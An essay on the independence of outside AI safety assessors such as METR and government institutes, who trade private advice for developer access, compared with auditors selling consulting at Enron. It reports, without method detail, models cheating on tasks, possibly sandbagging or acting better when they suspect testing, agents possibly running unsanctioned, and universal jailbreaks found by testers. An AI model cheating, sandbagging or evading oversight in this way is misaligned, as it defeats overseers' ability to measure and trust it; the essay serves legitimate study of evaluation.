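# Advice in Exchange for Access: Independence in AI Safety Assessment

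## What independent AI safety assessment is and what independence requires

In an independent AI safety assessment, an outside assessor examines an AI developer's models or safety practices and reports its judgement. The assessor may be a charity, a business or a government institute. The developers are companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. An assessment that tests a model before the public can use it is called a pre-deployment assessment.

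An assessor of frontier AI usually has to ask the developer for access to unreleased models, records of a model's reasoning, internal documents, and staff who can explain them. Developers typically grant this access through one-off contracts whose terms outsiders rarely see, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for improving such assessments. In return, many assessors give developers private feedback and recommendations, and this exchange puts their independence in question.

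### What assessors examine

Much of the work is measuring capabilities, especially those that could help someone do harm. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes several methods. Its staff run large sets of questions that software grades automatically. They give a model tools and see how far it gets in a multi-step task. They also ask specialists to probe the model by hand, and run studies that compare people using the model with people using other resources, such as internet search. A light automated round takes a few days, and a thorough one can take several weeks.

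Assessors also test safeguards, the measures a developer adds to stop a model from giving dangerous help, by trying to get round them. Some now also examine how a company uses and monitors its own models internally, and who decides what is safe enough. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the nonprofit METR asked whether AI agents at work inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but that they could not have made such an operation very hard to shut down. To reach this conclusion, METR needed access to the companies' best internal models and much unpublished information about how staff used and monitored them.

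For some purposes, an assessor can do without all this and work from released products and published documents. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen model evaluation reports since 2023, three of which METR marks as having no company involvement. All three concern Chinese models whose weights anyone could download. The other twelve, on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, were partnerships.

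Brundage and colleagues give reasons to expect public evidence to become less useful over time. A developer may keep its most dangerous systems for internal use or sell them only to selected customers. It may withhold details because criminals could exploit them. As systems grow more complicated, a final answer gives fewer clues to how the model reached it. A capable model might also deliberately underperform in a test. Readers of a developer's own report also cannot tell whether the company softened or left out a bad result.

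A test from June 2026 shows how quickly an outside assessor meets these limits. METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. The model often cheated, and the estimate was about 11.3 hours if METR counted cheating as failure but more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR trusted neither number and judged the model's abilities partly from other scores that OpenAI had shared and from the general trend. It added that later models might merely learn to hide bad behaviour better, and that ordinary pre-deployment testing could not rule this out without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

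### The main assessors

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It began inside another nonprofit, the Alignment Research Center, became a separate organisation in late 2023, and gets most of its funding from donations. Apollo Research also evaluates models, and aims to prevent AI systems that could pose catastrophic risks. It charges the parties it works for, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).

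The UK AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that built up its testing team from November 2023. Its task is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are. Its US counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brundage and colleagues report that the two bodies' pre-deployment tests found safety problems that developers fixed before release.

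The field is widening. In September 2026 the consultancy Accenture agreed to evaluate Anthropic's models from inside the company, as Anthropic describes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

### Evaluation, method review and audit

People often use "evaluation" and "audit" interchangeably, but the difference matters. Brundage and colleagues define an evaluation broadly, as any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. An audit is a narrower activity in which a qualified party systematically examines an organisation to give assurance either that its statements are accurate or that it meets applicable standards. An evaluation can end with a number and a list of caveats, but an audit has to reach a conclusion that people who never saw the evidence can rely on.

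In a method review, the assessor judges whether the developer's experiments or safety argument are sound, and may not test a model at all. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, includes an October 2025 review that made recommendations on OpenAI's risk experiments with a model called gpt-oss and described what OpenAI did in response. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its models posed very low catastrophic risk through automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. This finding concerns Anthropic's argument and leaves open whether the risk was in fact low.

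Reviewers' access varies greatly. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked from Anthropic's internal report alone, and they called their review relatively lightweight. For another section of the same August 2026 report, METR had extensive unpublished data as well. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk had been low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

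METR has been wary of the word "audit". Its staff tested GPT-4 and an early Claude in 2023, and some people took this for a form of oversight. In 2024 METR published a correction, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, in which it asked readers not to consider it to have audited either model and described the work as informal pilots or research collaborations. Under a non-disclosure agreement, the testers had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what they found, and nobody had formally expected the results to inform a decision about release. The testers' access was also too limited, because OpenAI had not let them fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for particular tasks) or given them the final version, which was more capable in some relevant respects.

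Access has improved a great deal since. For the June 2026 test, OpenAI supplied the final GPT-5.6 Sol, a variant it called "railfree", and the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Anthropic went further in October 2026, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that the team had six people and that the company could not veto their conclusions. Developers have also relaxed their control over publication, though unevenly. Anthropic let METR publish the main conclusions of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

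It is doubtful that any of this amounts to an audit. METR wrote that the public should not take the GPT-5.6 Sol test for "robust formal oversight", and the UK institute thought the science was too young for evaluators to certify a system as safe. An accountant checks a company's books against accounting rules that the company did not write, but METR's November 2026 review of the August risk report had to use Anthropic's own warning threshold. Anthropic conceded in September that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. The newest engagements are closer to an audit in the assessor's access than in its authority.

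### Independence and the threats to it

Accountants have worked on the problem of examiners whose independence is compromised for much longer than anyone in AI, and they have a shared vocabulary for it. The International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA) publishes the main text, the *International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants*, which more than 130 jurisdictions adopt, use or refer to. The Code does not bind AI assessors as such, but it already covers more than company accounts. IESBA's *2025 Handbook of the International Code of Ethics for Professional Accountants* (2025) adds independence standards for people who check companies' sustainability reporting.

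In the 2024 edition, IESBA distinguishes independence in fact from independence in appearance. Independence in fact, which accountants call independence of mind, means that the examiner reaches a conclusion without influences that compromise professional judgement. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances so significant that "a reasonable and informed third party" would probably conclude that the examiner's integrity, objectivity or scepticism had suffered. The third party need not be an accountant but must know and understand the relevant facts, so a stranger's vague suspicion would not be enough.

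An assessor's judgment can be independent even when the assessor has ties to the developer, and can be compromised even when it has no financial ties. An assessor who shares a house with the developer's engineers may still write an entirely fair report, while another with no financial ties may tone down a paragraph because it hopes to be invited back. Outsiders can't directly observe whether judgment is independent, so rules in most professions address ties and payments, which outsiders can check.

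IESBA sorts the things that endanger independence into five threats. Each has a fairly obvious counterpart in AI.

- Self-interest: a financial or other interest sways the examiner. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*.
- Self-review: the examiner has to rely on its own earlier work and fails to judge it properly. METR prototyped the approach, since adopted by many developers, of tying planned safeguards to measured capabilities, and it now assesses companies whose policies build on that idea.
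- Advocacy: the examiner promotes the client's position until its objectivity suffers. An assessor would run into this if it defended a developer's release before a parliament and then tested the next model.
- Familiarity: a long or close relationship makes the examiner too sympathetic. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, a passage that Gyges (2026) quotes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*
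- Intimidation: pressure, real or merely perceived, deters the examiner from acting objectively. In METR's pilot with four developers, any of them could have withdrawn silently, for any reason, before approving the use of its unpublished information.

A threat in this sense is a reason to look harder, but it does not establish bias. The code requires the accountant to ask whether that informed third party would accept the situation. If not, the accountant must remove the cause of the threat, apply a safeguard that reduces it enough, or turn down the work.

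Whether METR would pass such a test is disputed. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if the law held it to the standard that applies to accountants, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR's stated policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. Disclosure helps with the appearance of independence because it gives outsiders information to judge by, and Gyges's own case rests partly on METR's disclosure. But disclosure does not show that the evaluator's judgement is sound. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard for any evaluator that needs the developer's models and staff to do its work.

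### Two kinds of candour

Candour means saying what one knows, including what is unwelcome. Assessors owe it to the public, which will mostly never see the evidence. METR gave a useful example in its *Frontier Risk Report*. It admitted that its need for good working relationships with the companies had affected some of its judgement calls, including how hard to push back on redactions, but it stood by its conclusions.

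The assessor depends on the candour of the developer's staff. An engineer who is willing to talk can mention things that the assessor didn't think to ask for in a document request. During the GPT-5.6 Sol assessment, OpenAI told METR about internal incidents, and METR counted this in OpenAI's favour. Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to speak directly to its employees.

These two kinds of candour can conflict. IESBA defends confidentiality on the ground that clients speak more freely when they know their information will go no further, and the same is presumably true of an AI researcher who is worried about a training run. If an assessor published everything it heard, people might soon tell it very little. But keeping every confidence may leave it with almost nothing to tell the public, even if it learns a great deal.

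Advice creates a similar difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute wants evaluators to be an independent source of verification and also a "constructive partner" to developers, for instance by telling them which attacks their safeguards fail to stop. Acting on such a warning will probably make a developer's model safer, but the assessor may later have to judge the repaired safeguard while still needing the developer's cooperation. Giving advice can therefore weaken the assessor's judgement of the system, which raises the questions of how often this happens and what would prevent it.

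## What assessors give developers and what they receive

Most engagements between assessors and developers follow a similar pattern. The two sides agree on what the assessor will examine. The developer provides models, documents or staff time, and the assessor tests the models or reads the documents. The developer hears the results before the public does, and often fixes some of the problems before a report comes out. The same two organisations may then work together again on the next model.

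### How an engagement runs

OpenAI describes its outside assessments as invitations to experts. Governments have used formal agreements. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), announced that it would have access to major new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before and after release. According to Nextgov's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024), it also intended to give the companies feedback on safety improvements. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2024) reported that the AI Safety Institute would prepare this feedback with its British counterpart.

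The next step is to settle the scope, which depends on the kind of assessment. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (OpenAI, 2025) describes three forms. In an independent evaluation, an outside team applies its own methods to an early version of a model. In a methodology review, outsiders judge how OpenAI measured a risk and interpreted the results. In subject-matter expert probing, specialists try out the model on realistic tasks from their field and answer a survey. For example, OpenAI asked a panel to judge how much GPT-5 would help a novice in biology. An independent evaluation leaves the assessor the most freedom, whereas the specialists' survey answers feed into an assessment that OpenAI itself makes.

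The developer then gives the assessor access. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave assessors early versions of the model, versions with fewer safeguards and some of its own test results, and it let several organisations read the model's chain of thought. In return, the assessor promises secrecy. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

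Assessors and developers continue to exchange information once the work has started. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions behind its judgement. It also questioned key employees and asked whether anyone at the company had blown the whistle about the report. Developers also advise assessors. OpenAI says in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that it now sends evaluators guidance on getting the best performance out of its models and asks them to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its own coding agent. This makes assessors less likely to underestimate a model, but it also gives the developer some influence over the test's design.

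METR has published the dates of one engagement, its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. On March 6 Anthropic sent a small METR team an unpublished supplement, and the team could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared Slack channel. METR sent Anthropic a draft list of disagreements on March 25 and a draft review on April 14. On April 27 it sent two finished versions, one about the report as it stood and one about the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it. Anthropic checked both and redacted nothing. METR published them on May 8, more than six weeks after it had told Anthropic about the disagreements.

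For that review, METR reused Anthropic's answers to more than two dozen questions from a review it had published in March. According to METR's list of publications, it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports five times between October 2025 and November 2026. An assessor that has done several reviews knows where to look, unlike a newcomer.

### Advice on method: the gpt-oss review

In 2025 OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and train further. It wanted to know whether a malicious actor could train the model to the level of dangerous ability that OpenAI calls "High", so it ran that kind of training itself. Few outsiders have the infrastructure to repeat such experiments, so OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. It gave them an early draft of its paper, details of the training data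 and an hour to question the authors.

OpenAI limited the task to recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, that would draw out more of the model's dangerous abilities or add tests, and that its staff could carry out within 14 business days using data they could get. METR did not consider whether OpenAI should release the model.

METR (2025) made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as highly urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had already beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests and fell short only on ProtocolQA, so this one test could matter a good deal. METR asked for further checks on it, and an earlier version turned out to have overstated performance. OpenAI corrected the test and ran all the models again. It also added more relevant training data,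 stated what resources it assumed an attacker would have, and showed how often the model failed a task because it refused rather than because it was unable to do it.

By METR's count, OpenAI carried out eight of the 17 recommendations and part of a ninth. It took up five of METR's seven suggestions for drawing out the model's abilities but only two of its six for extra tests. In the model card, the document it publishes with a model, OpenAI counted 22 recommendations from all the reviewers and said it had acted on 11, including nine of the 12 urgent ones. Subtracting METR's 17 recommendations, six of them urgent, would leave the other reviewers with six urgent recommendations out of only five in total, so the two organisations must have grouped or labelled some of the advice differently.

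OpenAI published its reasons for turning down three urgent recommendations. The first was to give the model several attempts in every evaluation and keep the best, which OpenAI thought would add little to what it had already tried. The second was to compare how often open and closed models refused. OpenAI replied that it would learn little from this because its closed models hardly ever refused the harmless stand-in tasks it was using. The third was to drop ProtocolQA from the criteria, but OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests did not. This recommendation also conflicted with METR's request for a more robust ProtocolQA, so OpenAI could not have followed both.

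METR was least satisfied with OpenAI's answer to the more basic question of what would count as "High". It had asked for clear criteria, but OpenAI described a holistic judgement. When METR raised the point again, OpenAI said it had preregistered internal thresholds for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them. OpenAI was thus more willing to take advice on how to run its experiments than to give outsiders what they needed to check its conclusion.

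### Reports of weaknesses: the government testers

From May 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) attacked the safeguards that OpenAI was building against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes a loop in which the testers probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the testers probed again. The teams met about once a week until the release of GPT-5 in August. OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes, its internal policy guidance and the reasoning of its safety-monitoring models, and switched off the account bans that would have stopped a real attacker. In return it received more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product, and others led it to change how it enforced its policies or trained its classifiers, the programs that flag dangerous content.

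CAISI's work with OpenAI that July was quicker. Its team found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. In some circumstances, a sophisticated attacker could have used them to take control of the computers the agent was using. CAISI reported the flaws immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

Anthropic's collaboration with the two institutes began as consultations and grew into continuing access. Anthropic says in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it gave the testers several early versions of its classifiers, the classifiers' real-time scores, and models with and without protection. The teams were in touch daily at critical times. The testers' discoveries included a universal jailbreak, a single method of attack that gets past the safeguards on many different requests.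 Anthropic decided a patch would not be enough and restructured its safeguards.

In 2026, UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks. OpenAI supplied the harmful requests that the testers tried to get the model to answer. The testers found a universal jailbreak, which OpenAI reported in its playbook.

Both UK AISI and CAISI, which is part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), regard helping the companies as part of their job. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* lists helping leading developers strengthen their systems among the purposes of this work. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) is more direct, stating that the president had tasked CAISI with collaborating with American developers and that it had "assisted" them for a year. Both institutes'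 announcements refer readers to OpenAI's and Anthropic's blog posts for what the testers found in 2025, so the companies whose products had the weaknesses wrote the most detailed public accounts of them.

### Criticism of an argument: Anthropic's risk reports

In its reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR advises the company on whether its arguments are sound. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their users' or developer's intentions. Anthropic published the report, along with an internal review and METR's review, as practice for obligations it might later have under its own safety policy.

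An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and six significant issues. The published version listed nine minor and three significant ones, because Anthropic had dealt with many of the originals. Some of the remaining issues were new, so the drop in the totals is not the number Anthropic fixed. METR also recommended that Anthropic summarise what it had redacted about how its models differed from one another. Anthropic said in its final report that it had shared an estimate of these differences with METR, but it did not make the estimate public.

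The public therefore saw a better argument than the one Anthropic had first made, along with a shorter list of complaints. METR has since changed its practice. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it published one review of the February text and another of the revised March text, and recommended that readers use the first. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low but not negligible. It worried mainly that the model might have behaved better because it could tell it was being tested.

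The review of May 2026 was harsher. Anthropic's main evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate its research was a survey of 16 employees. The lowest probability they could choose that the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months was "<50%", which METR thought far too coarse to rule anything out. Five employees at first gave a different answer. Anthropic followed up with each of them, then wrote that no participant thought the model met the threshold, although one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR recommended a larger sample, more neutral wording and an option such as "<1%". It expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer, and left that complaint out of its updated review.

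METR (2026) still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests and the fact that, after months of public use, nobody had credibly reported the model automating a field of research. With only the report to go on, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic gained a list of fixes for its reasoning and its survey, which is useful for the next report but did not make Claude safer.

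METR also helps developers with the policies behind such reports. Its *Progress Report* (2025), which covers September to November of that year, says that METR continued to support companies in developing their safety policies. In the same months, METR was starting a programme to assess the companies' risks.

### What assessors are paid

OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation in money, credits for using its models, or both. It says that payment never depends on the results, and that some assessors decline it. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market rate. It turns down work if the fee depends on the outcome, and it doesn't accept grants or investments from companies it evaluates. Neither UK AISI nor CAISI mentions payment in its account of the work with OpenAI and Anthropic.

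METR has never accepted funding from AI companies, and it cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But it uses "significant free tokens" from developers for its evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and developers charge by the token. METR doesn't say what the free ones are worth in its description of its funding, so an outsider can't tell how much it would cost to replace them.

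Assessors can test a model better when they have more tokens. OpenAI cites hacking exercises in which UK AISI raised the model's token budget from 10 million to 100 million. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at 100 million. An assessor limited to 10 million tokens would have substantially underestimated the model.

METR could presumably use donations to buy tokens for released models, as any other customer would, but donations cannot buy access to unreleased models or to a company's internal records.

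### Whether advice wins access

The published accounts of these engagements show that assessors advise developers and also receive access from them. They don't show that developers give access in return for the advice, so that conclusion is an inference.

Access and advice are most closely connected in method reviews, because OpenAI shared its draft paper and data specifically to get recommendations. None of the developers or assessors in these cases makes the much stronger claim that an assessor gets access because its earlier advice was useful, or that it would be denied access if it only tested and published.

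Anthropic and OpenAI both say that deeper access helped the government testers find more serious weaknesses, and OpenAI adds that continuing collaborations yield more than one-off tests. A company that believes this has a reason to give more access to the testers who help it most. Anthropic's collaboration with the institutes, which grew from consultations into regular access, is consistent with that motive.

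However, the evidence fits other explanations just as well. The institutes have expertise in national security that the companies lack, and companies may find it awkward to refuse a government. OpenAI says it also wants outside testing to build trust in its own work. Developers also sometimes give a lot of access for work that mainly produces a public judgement, as four did for METR's *Frontier Risk Report*.

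METR's history with Anthropic is suggestive too. Five months after METR called the evidence in the February report inadequate, Anthropic gave a METR team access like an employee's, so published criticism evidently does not end a relationship automatically. But in all three reviews up to May, METR had agreed with Anthropic about how high the risk was, so nobody knows how a damaging verdict would have affected the relationship. To settle the matter, researchers would need to see how developers choose their assessors, or compare the access of equally skilled assessors who do and do not give private advice.

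### The case for the exchange

The strongest argument for private feedback is speed. If CAISI had published the flaws in ChatGPT Agent before telling OpenAI, attackers could have used them. Because it told OpenAI first, users were exposed for about one more business day. The work on biological misuse took months, but by OpenAI's account UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Towards the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to get past them, and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker.

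The exchange also improves the tests. Anthropic found that testers who had its documentation could aim at the most valuable targets instead of searching blindly. In the gpt-oss review, the reviewers helped OpenAI improve its own testing. Their questions led it to correct a test that its safety judgement partly relied on.

Some findings are out of reach for an outsider. Apollo tested whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly if it had reason to think that high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly, but Apollo could also read its reasoning, and found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test in 52% of these samples and none of the control samples. Anyone who saw only the answers would have been too confident in the result. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) similarly credits the access behind the *Frontier Risk Report* with allowing METR to put a limit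 on the risk without the caveats of its earlier projects.

Most of the evidence for faster repairs comes from the companies that made them, which have a strong incentive to report success. Repairs also make a published result harder to interpret. AI Lab Watch's blog post *ChatGPT Agent* points out that after the testers had found vulnerabilities and OpenAI had fixed them, it was unclear how hard it would be to find more. UK AISI's view that attacks had become difficult by the end of testing partly answers this, but it would be more informative if the testers published how long they needed to break the repaired version.

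## What happened when auditors also sold consulting

Company auditors have faced a similar problem on a much larger scale. A public company must have an outside firm audit its accounts, and in the 1990s the big audit firms also sold those companies non-audit services such as tax advice, computer systems and management consulting. Companies' use of these services grew by 26% a year between 1993 and 1999, compared with 9% for audits, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Effect of Nonaudit Fees on Accounting Practices*.

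Selling consulting to an audit client can compromise the audit in several ways. Quick, Sánchez Toledano and Sánchez Toledano (2023) reviewed 124 studies in *The impact of auditor-provided non-audit services on audit quality*. They note that consulting is more profitable than auditing, so a firm has more to lose by upsetting a client that buys both. Consulting also brings the threats of familiarity and self-review, because the firm works closely with the client's managers and may later have to audit arrangements that its own staff designed. A more cynical possibility, from a 1984 model by the accounting scholar Rick Antle, is that managers who can't openly pay for a lenient audit can instead overpay the auditor for consulting.

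### DeAngelo's argument

In 1981 the accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo argued that an auditor has something to lose even if it sells only audits. Simunic and Stein (1986) lay out the steps of the argument in *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing*. A new auditor has to learn how the client's business works, so the first audit costs more to do than later ones. Rival firms know this when they bid, so they offer to do the first audit at a loss and expect to recover the loss in later years, when their costs have fallen.

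Suppose the first audit costs the firm $150,000 and each later one $100,000, and the firm charges a flat $110,000 a year for five years. It loses $40,000 in the first year and earns back $10,000 in each of the next four. A competitor can't easily undercut it, because the competitor would also have to pay to learn the client's business. But if the client leaves after the second year, the auditor has lost $30,000. The client's managers can therefore threaten to leave, which gives the auditor a reason to keep them happy.

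Economists call the yearly $10,000 a quasi-rent. Consulting can increase it, because a firm that already knows the client from consulting may be able to do the audit at lower cost. The firm also stands to lose its profit on the consulting.

The second half of DeAngelo's argument is more reassuring. If an auditor bends the rules for one client and people find out, its signature loses value and its other clients may leave. A firm with 50 clients like the one above would be risking $490,000 a year from the other 49 to protect $10,000. A firm with a single client has no other income to risk, so DeAngelo concluded that large firms should be more independent than small ones. Simunic and Stein were not convinced of the premise behind the whole argument, that auditing has a significant learning curve, because nobody had yet shown this from data.

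A client too small to matter much to an audit firm as a whole may still matter a great deal to the partner who runs its audit. In *Does Size Matter?*, Reynolds and Francis (2000) matched 6,747 American companies with the 499 local offices that audited them for the five largest firms, the Big Five. Measured by clients' sales, each firm's largest client made up less than 0.2% of its audited business. In the local offices, which negotiate with clients and sign the reports, the average client made up about 8%, and some offices had only one public company on their books.

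Reynolds and Francis expected that depending on large clients might make local audit offices lenient, but they found the opposite. Among 2,439 companies that were losing money or cash, those that were large relative to the office's other clients were more likely to get a going-concern opinion, the auditor's warning that a company may not survive the next year. Larger clients also had less room to adjust their profits. Reynolds and Francis thought the likely reason was that a failed audit of a big company brings bigger lawsuits and does more damage to the auditor's reputation. Francis, who held a professorship named after the audit firm KPMG, sent the paper to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator, which was considering a ban on consulting for audit clients. However, the study did not look at consulting fees, and within two years an auditor had collapsed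 because of a very large client.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

The energy company Enron was the seventh-largest public company in the United States when it declared bankruptcy on December 2, 2001. Its auditor was Arthur Andersen, one of the Big Five accounting firms. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *The Role of the Board of Directors in Enron's Collapse* (2002), Enron paid Andersen about $52 million in 2000, roughly $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting. The consulting fees had overtaken the audit fees only the year before.

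Andersen also did much of Enron's internal auditing, the checks a company runs on its own books and controls. Enron called the combination "an integrated audit", and its directors found it reassuring. Robert Jaedicke, who chaired the board's audit committee, thought it a real advantage that Andersen helped design the most complicated deals from the start. Andersen charged $5.7 million for advice on Enron's dealings with partnerships called LJM and Chewco. Enron's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, ran the LJM partnerships. Andersen also advised at every stage on the Raptors, deals that were meant to protect Enron against investment losses but were backed by Enron's own shares.

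Andersen knew that much of this was risky. David Duncan, who led its Enron team, briefed Enron's audit committee in February 1999 on accounting practices that Andersen rated as high risk. In his notes for the meeting he wrote that Andersen was "on board with all of these" but that many of them "push limits". Andersen's internal reviews for 1999 and 2000 put Enron in the highest risk category. On February 5, 2001, 14 senior partners met to decide whether to keep Enron as a client. They discussed Fastow's conflict of interest and Enron's aggressive way of structuring deals, and decided to keep it.

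The same month, an internal Andersen e-mail suggested concern about how Enron was disclosing the partnerships. One week later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Internal Report Cites Extensive Abuse at Enron*, an Andersen partner told the audit committee that the firm had reviewed the disclosure for adequacy and would sign off on it. In March, Andersen removed Carl Bass, a senior partner, from overseeing the Enron work at Enron's request.

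In the autumn, Andersen concluded that the accounting method it had advocated for the Raptors broke accounting rules, and it required a correction that cut Enron's shareholders' equity by $1.2 billion. Several directors said this was when they first learned that Enron was in trouble. In June 2002 a jury convicted Andersen of obstructing justice by destroying Enron documents, and the firm stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

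A special committee of Enron's board concluded that Andersen had not met its professional responsibilities. CNN Money's *Enron scathed in report* (2002) quotes Andersen's C.E. Andrews dismissing the committee's report as "nothing more than a self-review". His complaint was awkward because Andersen had just had to undo its own advice. In a statement carried by Accountancy Age's *Andersen Statement, 2 February 2002* (2002), Andersen blamed poor business decisions by Enron's executives and board.

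The directors told the Senate investigators that Andersen had never passed on its many concerns. Jaedicke remembered that whenever the committee asked Andersen how it felt about the deals, "the usual expression was one of comfort". Duncan's colleague Thomas Bauer said through a lawyer that Andersen had described certain areas to the committee as "pushing the limits". The briefing papers support Bauer, and the investigators accepted that Andersen had warned the committee, but they found that it had not recommended any change. Andersen continued to approve the accounts, so investors heard none of these concerns.

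### What one case can't show

The fees Enron paid Andersen do not prove that consulting corrupted the audit, although many people drew that lesson. Without any consulting, Andersen would still have earned about $25 million a year from Enron's audit, and by DeAngelo's argument this alone gave it a reason to keep the client. Bass's removal fits either explanation, since a company can ask for a different partner whether or not it buys consulting.

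Enron's split between audit and non-audit spending was not unusual either. The Investor Responsibility Research Center (IRRC 2002) found that almost three-quarters of what more than 1,200 large American companies paid their auditors in fiscal 2000 was for non-audit work, compared with just over half at Enron. If this share had been decisive, many other companies should have been in more danger than Enron. Ghosh, Kallapur and Moon (2009) point out that economic theory never gave it much importance. An auditor's temptation depends on how much of its total revenue comes from one client, whatever the client is paying for.

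The evidence on self-review is stronger. Andersen helped design Enron's Raptors, approved the accounting for them and later decided that the accounting was wrong. Ignorance alone doesn't explain this well, because Andersen's partners had recorded their doubts for years. But we can't know whether an auditor that had never advised on the deals would have acted differently.

### What the fee studies found

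To study more than single cases, researchers needed to know what companies paid their auditors. In the United States, most of this information was private until February 2001, when the SEC began requiring public companies to disclose it. The SEC had worked from data suggesting that about a quarter of audit clients bought other services from their auditors. In the first wave of disclosures, more than 95% did, and at the average company those services made up about half of what it paid its auditor.

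Frankel, Johnson and Nelson (2002) studied 3,074 of these disclosures in *The relation between auditors' fees for nonaudit services and earnings management*. Earnings management means shaping reported profits to hit a target, often without breaking any accounting rule. One sign of it is a company exactly meeting stock analysts' profit forecast, or beating it by a cent a share, because a small adjustment could have made the difference. Companies that paid high non-audit fees did this more often and fell just short less often. According to MIT Sloan Management Review, a typical company was 8% more likely to meet or just beat the forecast if its share of non-audit fees was in the top quarter rather than the bottom quarter.

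A second test used discretionary accruals. Accruals are the difference between a company's profit and the cash from its operations, and the discretionary part is the amount that differs from what a statistical model predicts for the industry. High non-audit fees went with larger discretionary accruals but high audit fees went with smaller ones, which is hard to explain if any money from a client makes an auditor more lenient. A third test, on whether companies reported slightly higher profits than the year before, found no link. Karen Nelson thought this was because investors at the time cared more about forecasts.

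Ashbaugh, LaFond and Mayhew disputed the result in 2003. They too found, according to Quick and colleagues, that high non-audit fees went with larger discretionary accruals when they ignored the direction of the adjustment. But the link disappeared when they looked only at adjustments that raised profits, and they found nothing unusual in how often companies met analysts' forecasts or the previous year's profits. The direction matters because an auditor doing managers a favour will usually let them report more profit. But managers sometimes take an excessive loss in one year so that they can reverse it and report a higher profit in the next. An auditor who allows that is also being lenient, even though the first year's accounts show a lower profit.

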